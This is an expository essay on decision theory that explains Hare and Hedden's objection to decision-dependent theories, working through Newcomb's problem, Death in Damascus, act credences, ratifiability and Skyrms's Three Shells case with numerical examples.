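# Hare and Hedden on self-reinforcing and self-frustrating decisions

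## How believing you will do something can change whether you ought to do it

Decision theory studies how you should choose, given what you believe and value. Most of the relevant beliefs are about the world outside you, such as whether it will rain or what someone else has done. In self-reinforcing and self-frustrating decisions, your expectation about which option you are about to take also matters. In a self-reinforcing decision, an option looks better the more you believe you will choose it, while in a self-frustrating decision it looks worse. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden use such cases in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015) to argue against a family of theories that includes causal decision theory, one of the two most prominent accounts of rational choice.

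### The subjective ought

Hare and Hedden begin with an example in which the host of a party offers you hors d'oeuvres. You are hungry, the food looks good, and eating it would please the host. But you have no way of knowing that it contains a lethal strain of botulism. In one sense you ought to leave the food alone, because it will kill you, but in another sense you ought to eat it, because everything you believe favors eating it. This second sense is called the subjective ought, which is what a person ought to do given what they believe, whatever the facts are.

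What you objectively ought to do can differ from what you subjectively ought to do, even when you know that they differ. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) gives an example with three closed boxes. You know that the middle one holds $9. One of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other nothing, and your credence (your degree of belief, between 0 and 1) is 0.5 for each arrangement. The $10 is in fact on the right, so objectively you should take the right-hand box. Subjectively you should take the middle one, even though you know that one of the others holds more, because a sure $9 is better than the average of $5 you would expect from either outer box.

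A change in belief can therefore change what you subjectively ought to do. If you learn about the botulism, you should put the food down. Nobody disputes that. Hare and Hedden use the term "decision dependence" for the narrower claim that what you subjectively ought to do at a time sometimes depends on what you believe you will do *at that same time*.

Decision dependence concerns a person's act credence, meaning their credence that they will choose a given option in the decision they face now. Hare and Hedden oppose any theory on which this credence affects what the person ought to do. Letting a belief about what you will do next month affect what you should do today is ordinary planning. For example, Professor Procrastinate, a stock character discussed in Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), expects never to write a review he has good reason to write, so he may do best to decline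 the invitation.

### Causal and evidential expected value

Causal decision theory (CDT) and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), both rate an option by an average. In Spencer's notation:

- *a* is an option.
- *k* is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how what you care about depends causally on what you choose.
- *u(ak)* is the value to you of taking *a* when *k* is true.
- *C(k)* is your present credence in *k*.
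- *C(k|a)* is your credence in *k* on the supposition that you choose *a*.

The causal expected value of an option is

U(a) = Σ C(k) · u(ak)

and its evidential expected value is

V(a) = Σ C(k|a) · u(ak)

where Σ means that you add up the products for all the dependency hypotheses. Both formulas use the same values and differ only in the weights. According to CDT you ought to choose an option with the highest U, and according to EDT an option with the highest V. The letters go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the causal view in similar terms: choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even if performing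 them is a sign of bad outcomes that they do not cause.

The two averages usually agree, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both.

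Suppose that she is 90% reliable, whichever way people choose. Given that you take one box, your credence that the million is there is 0.9, so V(one box) is $900,000. Given that you take both, it is 0.1, so V(two boxes) is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. EDT therefore favours one box. U instead uses the same credence for both options. If *x* is your present credence that the opaque box is full, U(one box) is $1,000,000*x*, and U(two boxes) is $1,000 more, so CDT favours two boxes.

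Your act credence does affect the value of each option here. Let *q* be your credence that you will take one box. Then *x* is 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8*q*. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, U(one box) rises from $100,000 to $900,000, and U(two boxes) rises from $101,000 to $901,000. Taking two boxes therefore looks better by $1,000 however confident you are that you will take one.

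So CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem does not depend on what you believe you will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hare and Hedden among the philosophers who favour taking one box, but their complaint about decision dependence is separate, and someone who would take both boxes still has to answer it.

### A self-frustrating decision: Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) gives the standard example of a self-frustrating decision, *Death in Damascus*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

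Gibbard and Harper then have the man learn that Death draws up an appointment book weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. Going to Aleppo would be strong evidence that the book names Aleppo, and the same holds for Damascus, but nothing he does now can alter the book.

Put yourself in his place, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Let the predictions be 90% reliable for both cities, and let *p* be your credence that you will go to Aleppo. Your credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. In Damascus you survive if the book names Aleppo, and in Aleppo you survive if it does not. So

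U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Suppose you have almost decided to ride, so *p* is 0.9. Then U(Aleppo) is 0.18 and U(Damascus) is 0.82, and CDT recommends staying. If this persuades you to stay and *p* drops to 0.1, the two values swap and CDT recommends riding. Each option's U falls as you become more confident that you will choose it. Neither option is ratifiable, meaning that neither still has the highest U on the supposition that you choose it. The two values are equal only at *p* = 0.5, and some causal theorists hold that rational deliberation would lead you to that point, called a deliberative equilibrium.

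EDT does not have this problem. V is 0.1 for both cities, because Death will probably be in whichever one you go to, and it stays 0.1 whatever the value of *p*.

The instability remains even when the cities are not perfectly symmetric, though the point at which CDT's advice changes moves. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, considers a version in which making the journey reduces the value of the outcome by a tenth of the value of survival. With the 90% predictor, V(Damascus) is still 0.1 while V(Aleppo) falls to 0, so EDT now firmly favours staying. U(Aleppo) becomes 0.8 − 0.8*p*, so CDT recommends the journey when *p* is below about 0.44 and staying when it is above.

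### A self-reinforcing decision: two boxes of unequal value

Here is a simple example of a self-reinforcing decision, which is not one of Hare and Hedden's own. You may take one of two closed boxes, A and B. A predictor, who is 90% reliable both for people who take A and for people who take B, has already filled one of them. If she predicted that you would take A, she put $100 in A. If she predicted that you would take B, she put $60 in B. The other box is empty.

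Let *p* now be your credence that you will take A. Your credence that the money is in A is 0.1 + 0.8*p*, by the same sum as before, and so

U(A) = 10 + 80p

U(B) = 54 − 48p

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.34. Below that CDT recommends B, and above it A.

Suppose two people face these boxes, agree about the predictor and care equally about money. One has a credence of 0.8 that she will take A, which makes U(A) $74 and U(B) $15.60. The other has a credence of 0.2, which makes U(A) $26 and U(B) $44.40. According to CDT, the first ought to take box A and the second box B, even though they differ only in what they expect themselves to do. As the second person becomes more certain of taking B, U(B) rises towards $54 and U(A) falls towards $10, so there is no wavering of the Damascus kind.

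The evidential values are $90 for A and $54 for B, at every value of *p*. People who take A get $90 on average, and people who take B get $54. A causal theorist can reply that this comparison is irrelevant for someone who is nearly sure to take B, because in her case the money is probably already in B, and if she took A she would probably find it empty. This is true, but her grounds for thinking so include her own expectation of taking B. Hare and Hedden dispute whether such an expectation should be able to support the choice it predicts.

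### Where the dependence comes from

The same piece of algebra covers all three problems. With two options, *a* and *b*, and an act credence *p* for *a*, your credence in each dependency hypothesis is

C(k) = p · C(k|a) + (1 − p) · C(k|b)

If you put this into the formula for U, the gap U(a) − U(b) turns out to be a straight line in *p*, with slope

Σ [C(k|a) − C(k|b)] · [u(ak) − u(bk)]

The slope is negative in Death in Damascus, positive in the case of boxes A and B, and zero in Newcomb's problem.

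| Credence in the first option | Newcomb: U(one box) − U(two boxes) | Damascus, free journey: U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) | Unequal boxes: U(A) − U(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | +0.8 | −$44 |
| 0.25 | −$1,000 | +0.4 | −$12 |
| 0.5 | −$1,000 | 0 | +$20 |
| 0.75 | −$1,000 | −0.4 | +$52 |
| 1 | −$1,000 | −0.8 | +$84 |

The slope differs from zero only if your choice is evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true and the advantage of one option over the other varies between hypotheses. Carrying an umbrella gives you no new evidence about the weather once you have read the forecast, so the first bracket is zero and your act credence has no effect. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem, where taking two boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor did. Even a nonzero slope may change only the size of the advantage, because CDT's advice changes only if the line crosses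 zero somewhere between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1.

The algebra holds the conditional credences C(k|a) fixed as *p* changes. Jeffrey conditioning, a standard rule for revising your credences when you become more or less confident of something without becoming certain of it, does the same. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accordingly traces decision dependence to this rule and CDT's formula for U, with no further assumption about agents or predictors. The evidential formula uses only the conditional credences, so V does not change.

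### Whether you can have credences about your own choice

All of this assumes that there is such a number as *p*, which some philosophers deny. Rabinowicz distinguishes two forms of this denial in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing does not give any of their options a credence of exactly 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, they give their options no credences at all. Decision dependence as worked out above is compatible with the weak thesis, because a *p* of 0.2 or 0.8 is enough to produce it, but not with the strong thesis, because then *p* has no value.

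In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn based an argument for the strong thesis on how people bet on their own actions. Many philosophers measure a credence by a betting rate, which is the price you would think fair for a bet divided by the prize. Suppose option A is worth 0 to you and option B is worth 5. If you are offered a bet that costs 90 and pays 100 if you choose A, you should accept it and choose A, for a net gain of 10. If you are instead offered a bet that costs 1 and pays 4 if you choose A, you should refuse it despite the far better odds, because a net gain of 3 is not enough to make A better than B. Your willingness to bet depends on the net gain, not the odds. You therefore have no betting rate for A, and if credences are betting rates, you have no credence that you will choose A. Spohn added that act credences would play no role in your decision, since you simply choose the option you like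 best, however probable it was that you would choose it.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose you prefer *a* to *b*, and someone offers you a bet that pays 1 if you choose *a*. You could safely pay any price up to 1 and then choose *a*. If your fair price is your credence, you are certain that you will choose *a*. Levi holds that something is an option for you only if you regard it as a serious possibility, so *b* is no longer an option, and a rule of choice has nothing left to rule out. He calls act credences "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned," though he does not call them incoherent.

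Both arguments rely on the link between credences and bets, which is weak when the bet is on your own choice. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, observes that he is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less so if a million dollars depended on it, because the bet would affect whether he fell asleep. A bet on your own choice likewise affects what you choose, so it is a poor measure of how likely you thought the choice was beforehand. Against Levi, Hájek adds that being certain you will order the red wine does not make you unable to order the white. You may also be sure that you will choose rationally while you are still working out which choice is rational.

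The case for act credences is mostly that you have evidence about what you will choose. You know how you have chosen before and how people like you tend to choose. Onlookers may use such facts to form credences about your choice, and it would be odd if you alone could not, since you can also notice which way you are leaning. Hájek follows James Joyce, who argued in a 2002 paper on Levi that an agent's own volition supplies evidence that overrides any evidence others have. Rabinowicz points out that if you had a well-founded credence yesterday about today's choice, and you still have the same evidence and remember your reasoning, it is hard to see why the credence would disappear when you begin to deliberate. He suggests that a defender of the strong thesis could say that you still have the credence but the part of your mind that chooses has no access to it.

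Even if the strong thesis were true, it would be an awkward defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus your credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If you have no *p*, you cannot have that credence either, because a credence of 0.5 about the book, for example, would fix *p* at 0.5. Without a credence about the book there is no U for either city, so CDT would no longer give conflicting advice about Aleppo, but only because it would give none. Hájek, crediting Hedden, says more generally that CDT seems to need act credences wherever choices are correlated with dependency hypotheses. EDT would fare better, because V needs only credences conditional on acts, and Rabinowicz argues that an agent could have these without having credences for the acts themselves. He is replying to Spohn, who thought that EDT would also be in difficulty because the usual definition of a conditional probability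 divides by the probability of the act.

Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, accepts Hájek's diagnosis of several of the arguments. But she objects that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, and so misses a real puzzle about how a deliberating agent should treat evidence of what they are likely to do.

Hieronymi, in a draft from April 2026, offers a way of thinking about that puzzle. She holds that a prediction answers the question of whether you *will* do something, which evidence bears on, while a decision answers the question of whether *to* do it, which reasons for acting bear on. Predicting that you will do something therefore never amounts to deciding to do it, but you can do both. Suppose a close friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust the friend's judgement and so become confident of it yourself, although you have not yet decided and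 do not yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. You can still make the decision without first setting the prediction aside. If that is right, the weak thesis is false as well, and you can deliberate even with an act credence of 1.

Hieronymi calls such cases happy, because what you predict you will do is also what you would decide to do. Death in Damascus is not among her examples, but it is an unhappy case for a follower of CDT who is certain of what she will do. If she is certain she will go to Aleppo, CDT favors staying in Damascus, and vice versa. The case of the two unequal boxes is stranger, because a follower of CDT who is certain she will take B also rates B higher, so her prediction and decision agree, yet on average she gets $36 less than people who take A.

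## Hare and Hedden's case against decision dependence, and the replies

Hare describes the paper as "about (really against)" theories that imply decision dependence. Hare and Hedden define the term and oppose such theories, but the reasons below for opposing them are reconstructions that use the examples of Death in Damascus and the two unequal boxes.

### What the subjective ought is for

In *Options and the subjective ought*, Hedden (2012) sets three conditions on what counts as one of your options. You must be able to do it, you must believe you are able to do it, and which options you have must depend only on your beliefs and desires. He concludes that your options are the decisions you are able to make. For example, the man in Damascus can decide to ride to Aleppo even if his camel turns out to be lame.

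These conditions are based on the idea that the subjective ought should guide a person who is deciding what to do, let others evaluate her choice in light of what she believed, and help them predict what she will do if she is rational. Its use in prediction is limited, since we may have evidence that someone's biases will keep her from doing what she subjectively ought to do.

Tying the subjective ought to the agent's own mind does not rule out decision dependence, because the agent's beliefs about what she will do are part of her mind. An opponent of decision dependence has to show that a theory does these jobs badly if its advice depends on such beliefs.

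### When a habit becomes a reason

Suppose you tend to reach for box B, for no particular reason, and you know this about yourself. If the habit is mild and your credence that you will take A is 0.3, U(A) is $34 and U(B) is $39.60. If it is strong and your credence is 0.05, U(A) is $14 and U(B) is $51.60. The stronger the habit, the more strongly CDT recommends following it, so CDT advises you not to break the habit partly because you probably won't.

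This is poor guidance, and the accompanying evaluation is odd too. According to CDT, following the habit is correct and overcoming it is a mistake, even though people who take A do better on average.

A causal theorist will say that the habit is evidence like any other. If a friend had seen the predictor put $60 in B, nobody would object to your taking B. But the friend's report would be just as good if you took A, whereas the evidence from your habit would not be, because supposing you take A, your credence that the money is in A is 0.9.

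The causal theorist can accept all of this and deny that it matters, since taking A would not move any money. That is the real disagreement, and it brings CDT's opponent close to EDT. The opponent can object that CDT's answer varies and take no position on which box is better. But if the opponent adds that everyone should take A because people who take it do better, the opponent is weighing the options by conditional credences, as EDT does.

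### When you cannot expect to follow the advice

In Death in Damascus, you cannot be confident both of where you will go and that you will follow CDT. Suppose you know your own credences and are certain that you will do whatever CDT recommends. If your credence *p* that you will go to Aleppo is above 0.5, CDT recommends Damascus, so you should be certain of going to Damascus and *p* should be 0. If *p* is below 0.5, by the same reasoning it should be 1. Only a credence of 0.5 is consistent with what you know about yourself, and at that credence the two options are equally good according to CDT.

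The same reasoning gives more than one answer for the unequal boxes, because you could be certain of taking either box and still follow CDT perfectly.

So an observer who knows what you want, what you believe about the predictor, and that you follow CDT still cannot predict what you will do in either case. She also needs to know what *you* expect to do, and in Damascus even that may not be enough, because the only expectation consistent with following CDT leaves the two cities tied. If you follow EDT instead, she can predict that you will take box A. EDT does no better than CDT when the journey to Aleppo is free, because V is then the same for both cities, but in Khan's version, where the journey is costly, she can predict that you will stay.

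The argument assumes that an agent knows her own credences exactly and never doubts that she will follow CDT. Few people are like that. Someone who is unsure whether she will follow CDT can be fairly confident that she will go to Aleppo, and CDT then implies only that she is about to make a mistake.

### What it costs to avoid the dependence

EDT avoids decision dependence in both cases, but it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, shows how this recommendation arises by first describing the boxes without a predictor, so that your choice is unrelated to what the opaque box holds. EDT and CDT then both recommend taking both boxes. When you add the predictor, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box and giving up a certain $1,000, although your choice still has no effect on the contents. If you think that a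 choice should be judged only by what it can affect, this is a serious drawback of EDT, even though its advice is steadier.

EDT's advantage also lasts only while the conditional credences stay fixed, and in the 1980s Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that they would not. As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that whatever makes a rational person's choice predictable works through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. A fact about her beliefs and desires that removes the choice's evidential value in this way is called a metatickle, by analogy with a twinge in the finger that reliably indicates whether the million is there.

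The argument removes the contrast between EDT and CDT in Death in Damascus. Suppose you notice that your credence in going to Aleppo is 0.9, and that this already gives you all the evidence your choice could give about the appointment book. Your credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.82, whichever city you suppose you go to. V(Damascus) is 0.82 and V(Aleppo) is 0.18, the same as the causal values, so EDT's advice now depends on your act credence too. Eells and Jeffrey wanted to defend EDT by showing that it could recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem. But if their argument works, EDT avoids recommending one box in that problem and also loses its advantage over CDT in Death in Damascus.

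It may not work in general. According to Huttegger, Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation as Eells and Jeffrey understood it does not reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger's own models produce more agreement, but the theories still conflict when a decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

Some other approaches avoid decision dependence more easily but do less. A rule that ranks options by their worst outcomes does not use credences, so it takes no account of how reliable the predictor is. Leonard Savage's theory, a standard one in economics, assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to acts. You still have to decide how likely it is that the book names Aleppo, and the theory does not specify whether your own plans should affect that probability.

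Huttegger lists Hare, Hedden and Arif Ahmed among philosophers who lean toward evidentialism. EDT is the obvious theory to adopt if you reject decision dependence, but you don't have to adopt it, and Hedden has since defended a different theory.

### Armendt's defence of plain CDT

A causal theorist can also accept that CDT's advice changes but deny that this is a fault, as Armendt does in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). He is answering Andy Egan. Hare and Hedden cite Egan's 2007 paper, which gives counterexamples to CDT.

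In Egan's example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is fairly confident that she will not shoot and that she would hit if she did. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

Suppose, to add some illustrative numbers, that her credence that a shot would hit is 0.2 given that she shoots and 0.9 given that she does not. If *s* is her credence that she will shoot, then

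U(shoot) = 8 − 14s

At *s* = 0.1 this is 6.6, so CDT recommends shooting. At *s* = 0.9 it is −4.6, so CDT recommends holding fire. V(shoot) is −6 whatever the value of *s*. Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Mary to shoot, and counts CDT's initial recommendation against the theory.

Armendt replies that Egan takes advice that was right for Mary's first beliefs and applies it after those beliefs have changed. When Mary starts to favor shooting, she learns that she probably has the lesion, and CDT's advice is then not to shoot. He calls the new advice an update rather than a retraction. Unlike an advisor who wavers for no reason, one who changes her advice as information comes in may be a good advisor, even if you eventually stop listening. Armendt also thinks that Egan's intuition comes from following Mary's deliberation for only one step. At the next step, Mary expects not to shoot,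 thinks that she probably lacks the lesion, and again has reason to shoot.

On this view, CDT needs no extra rule about when deliberation should end. If Mary gets tired or something interrupts her, the rational act is the one with the highest U given her beliefs at that moment. If she sees that the advice will keep changing until the options tie, Armendt suggests that she "just pick" one.

This is a good answer to the charge that CDT contradicts itself. It is less effective against the charge of decision dependence, because Armendt accepts that no single act is right for every deliberator. Suppose Mary and a twin with the same evidence about lesions are both interrupted, Mary when *s* is 0.1 and her twin when it is 0.9. Mary ought to shoot and her twin ought not to. Armendt can say that they have different information, but they differ only in how far each had got in thinking about the same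 question.

His reply also fits self-frustrating decisions better than self-reinforcing ones. If you expect to take box B, further deliberation of the kind he describes only makes you more confident that you will, so no later update corrects the advice. Picking at random would not be much better, because there is little reason to treat the credence at which the two boxes tie as special when a small change in either direction leads you away from it.

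### Fusco's use of decision dependence

Fusco goes further and uses decision dependence to defend CDT against a problem from Adam Elga's *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), which builds on work by Ahmed. In each of the problem's two bets, you either raise your hand or keep it down. You are very confident of D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature.

- In the first bet, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false.
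- In the second bet, you win a large prize if H is true, whatever you do, and a small bonus if you keep your hand down. H says that the distant past was such that, if D is true, you will raise your hand.

It seems clear that you should raise your hand in the first bet. The second bet is a version of Newcomb's problem. You cannot affect the distant past, so a causal theorist will normally say you should keep your hand down and collect the bonus.

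Elga proved that no single set of credences can support both answers. Write *R* for your credences on the supposition that you raise your hand, and *N* for your credences on the supposition that you keep it down. Then the two answers require

R(D) ≤ R(H) ≤ N(H) ≤ N(not D) < R(D)

which is impossible, because no number is less than itself. The first step holds because, if you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as well. The second comes from the second bet: if keeping your hand down is better however small the bonus, it cannot make the large prize less likely. The third holds because, if you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false. The last comes from the first bet, where raising your hand must give you the better chance of winning.

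Fusco objects that the chain combines inequalities from two different decisions, and so assumes that you have the same credences in both. The prizes differ, and they are evidence of what you are likely to do. In the first bet you will probably come to expect to raise your hand, which makes H more likely given your confidence in D. In the second you will expect to keep it down, which makes H less likely. Your credences in the two cases therefore differ by the time you act, and no single set of credences need satisfy all the inequalities. Fusco admits that this is "a modest exception to the Humean picture", on which what you want does not affect what it is rational for you to believe.

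The reply relies on decision dependence, so it will not persuade anyone who already rejects that view. It does show that a causal theorist who gives up decision dependence loses one way of avoiding Elga's problem. EDT avoids the problem by recommending that you raise your hand in both bets, which in the second bet is equivalent to taking one box.

### Hedden's counterfactual decision theory

Hedden (2022), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, defends the view that you should evaluate an act by the outcomes that would be likely to follow if you performed it. He presented this view in a talk and published a full defence in 2023. Philosophers usually treat it as a form of CDT, but Hedden argues that it is a different and better theory, because what an act causes can differ from what would happen if you performed it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024),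 replies that Hedden's view is the most popular version of CDT, and that all of CDT's founders accepted formulations of this kind.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken and a rock is already flying towards it. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the first one and cause the window to break, but the window would have broken anyway. Hedden grants that under existing versions of CDT, you shouldn't bother throwing. He objects that this does not fit the idea of choosing acts for the good results they cause. Gallow answers that CDT was always about what you can influence, and you cannot influence whether this window breaks.

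In another case, you want to go for a walk for its own sake. Hedden suggests that CDT would leave out the value of the walk, because an act does not cause itself. Gallow points out that the outcomes in CDT's formula already include the act. If the walk is worth 2, and you have an even chance of a dessert worth 2 whether or not you walk, Gallow's calculation gives 3 for walking and 1 for staying at home.

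Hedden's third case bears on decision dependence. You are almost certain that the laws of nature are deterministic, and you must take one of two bets on Q, the proposition that the laws and the initial state of the universe entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $10 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. But if you take bet B, Q cannot be true, so you will lose $1. Hedden holds that CDT wrongly favors B, while his own theory favors A.

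Gallow argues that the answer depends on what would have been different if you had chosen differently. Some philosophers think that the microscopic details of the distant past would have been slightly different. On that view A would win $1 if you took it, and every version of CDT recommends it. Others think that the past would have been the same and that a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred just before your choice. Gallow argues that on this second view, if you are in fact going to take B, then A would have lost you $10. With *p* as your credence that you will take A,

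U(A) = 11p − 10

U(B) = −1

A is better only if *p* is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Gallow says that Hedden's theory gives the same advice, since it uses the same judgments about what would happen. If so, Hedden's theory recommends A only to people already confident that they will take A.

Hedden would dispute this result. He thinks the laws would still determine your choice after such a violation, with a special clause for the place where it occurred, so Q would be true and A would win. Gallow replies that on David Lewis's account of laws, to which Hedden appeals, only regularities count as laws, and a clause about one place is not a regularity. Gallow also defends the changing advice. If you are confident that you will take B and that you have no control over the payouts, you are confident that B pays $9 more than A.

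The case of the two unequal boxes raises the same issue without any dispute about laws. The predictor filled one of the boxes yesterday. On the ordinary reading of "if you were to take A", which Gallow takes Hedden to share, the predictor would have made the same prediction. You would therefore find $100 in A only if the money is already there. Each box then has the same value as it does in CDT, so Hedden's theory also recommends B to people who are confident enough that they will take B.

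Hedden's theory is therefore decision dependent by his and Hare's definition, whether or not it counts as a form of CDT. Anyone who accepts both the theory and the earlier paper's conclusion needs a further rule for such cases, so that what you ought to do does not depend on what you expect to do.

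## Ratifiability: choosing only what still looks best once chosen

Richard Jeffrey proposed one such rule in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He wanted to keep the framework of EDT without its advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem. His idea was that you should choose an act that you would still rate at least as high as any other if you had finally decided on it. Jeffrey called such an act ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turns this informal idea into an exact test. To find out whether an option *a* is ratifiable:

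1. Suppose that you choose *a*.
2. Replace your credence in each dependency hypothesis, C(k), with C(k|a).
3. Use the new credences to recompute U for every option, including *a*:

U(b|a) = Σ C(k|a) · u(bk)

4. If no option now has a higher value than *a*, then *a* is ratifiable.

The value of *a* on its own supposition, U(a|a), is the same as V(a). With the 90% predictors used so far, the test gives these results:

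| Decision | Supposed choice | Its value | Value of the other option | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | No |
| Newcomb | Two boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| Unequal boxes | A | $90 | $6 | Yes |
| Unequal boxes | B | $54 | $10 | Yes |

The test does not use your act credence *p*, so the same options are ratifiable for two people who differ only in what they expect to do. This seems to be just what Hare and Hedden want, but a complete rule must also cover decisions in which no option passes the test or more than one does.

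### Why a choice should be ratifiable

Harper (1986) argues in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that choosing an unratifiable option undercuts itself. For example, deciding to ride to Aleppo gives you evidence against riding, and you could have foreseen this from your conditional credences. Harper therefore thinks ratifiability should override the ordinary instruction to maximize U.

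Skyrms proves a result that also supports the requirement. Suppose you know that you will think the matter over and then choose an option with the highest U, and you know which option each possible outcome of your thinking would lead you to choose. Then you must already be certain that you will choose a ratifiable option. This is because if *a* has the highest U after each outcome that would lead you to choose it, it also has the highest U when you know only that one of those outcomes has occurred, which for you is equivalent to supposing that you choose *a*.

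In Newcomb's problem, someone with this self-knowledge is certain that she will take both boxes. In Death in Damascus, nobody can have this self-knowledge, because there is no ratifiable option to be certain of choosing. The proof shows what self-aware followers of CDT must expect of themselves, not that everyone ought to choose ratifiable options. Skyrms allows that someone who sees that nothing is ratifiable may as well choose the option with the highest present U, which brings back decision dependence in Death in Damascus.

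### Strict and lexical rules

The strict rule forbids unratifiable options. In Death in Damascus it forbids both riding and staying, though the man must do one or the other. Harper accepts that CDT recommends nothing when no option is ratifiable, but thinks such cases are less common than they seem, because you can often use a chance device to choose.

Suppose you can toss a coin to choose the city, and Death can predict that you will toss it but not how it will land. Given that you toss, the book is equally likely to name either city, so riding, staying and tossing all give you a 0.5 chance of survival. No option beats tossing, so tossing is ratifiable. It also gives you a far better chance than the 0.1 you can expect from picking a city. However, as Skyrms notes, the drawbacks of randomizing might outweigh its benefit, or the predictor might be able to foresee the result.

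In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz suggests that you may not need a coin. If your options are decisions rather than outward acts, as Hedden argues, then being undecided between two acts could count as an option. Indecision would then be ratifiable in Damascus. Schwarz is not fully convinced, because a predictor could punish indecision just as she could punish coin-tossing.

The lexical rule is a simpler way to ensure that you always get advice. It ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, then orders the options within each group by V or by U. If nothing is ratifiable, you choose the highest-ranked unratifiable option. In the version of Damascus with a costly journey, if you order by V, you should stay, whatever you expect to do. Ordering by U gives the same advice as plain CDT, which depends on what you expect to do.

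The choice between V and U matters just as much for the unequal boxes, where both options are ratifiable and so the test eliminates neither. V selects A for everyone, while U again yields the same choice as plain CDT. Using a chance device to choose does not help. Suppose you could take A with a probability of about 0.34, the credence at which the two boxes tie, and B otherwise. If the predictor responded to that probability as she does to your credence, this mixture would also be ratifiable, but it would be worth only $37.50.

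The lexical rule with V is therefore attractive to someone who rejects decision dependence but would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It removes one-boxing before V can favour it, and it selects A. However, it runs into problems when there are three options.

### Three Shells

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, use a counterexample that Skyrms devised in 1984. You may take one of three shells, J, K and L. A reliable predictor has already placed money under them according to which shell she expected you to take:

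| Prediction | Under J | Under K | Under L |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

For simplicity, this example treats her as perfectly reliable. If you suppose that you take J, J is worth $1 and the others nothing, so J is ratifiable. If you suppose that you take K, K is worth $9 but L is worth $10, so K is unratifiable. L is unratifiable for the same reason. The lexical rule therefore requires you to take J and get $1, whether you rank the options by V or by U, although taking K or L would get you $9.

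Spencer and Wells object that the rule treats ratifiability as infinitely valuable, though it does not make an option better. They think you ought to take J only if you are already highly confident that you will. That makes the right answer depend on your act credence, so an opponent of decision dependence cannot object in those terms. She can instead say that J is the wrong choice for everyone, because people who take K or L get $9. On either view, the lexical rule gives steady advice that is bad for most people.

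Harper discusses a version with different prizes and again appeals to mixtures. With the payoffs above, tossing a coin between K and L is ratifiable and worth $9.50 if the predictor is equally likely to have expected either shell when you toss. Ordering by V now selects the coin toss. Harper orders by U instead, so the answer still depends on what you expect to do. If *j* is your credence that the predictor expected J, J is worth *j* dollars and the toss is worth 9.5(1 − *j*) dollars, so on his rule you should take J if *j* is above about 0.90.

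Johan Gustafsson has proposed a revised ratificationism meant to give the intuitively right answer in a case of Egan's with this structure, without requiring a mixture. Such a revision has to readmit K and L without also readmitting one-boxing. Admitting every option whose V is at least as high as that of any ratifiable option would not work, because the option with the highest V would always be admitted, and ranking the admitted options by V would then give the same advice as EDT.

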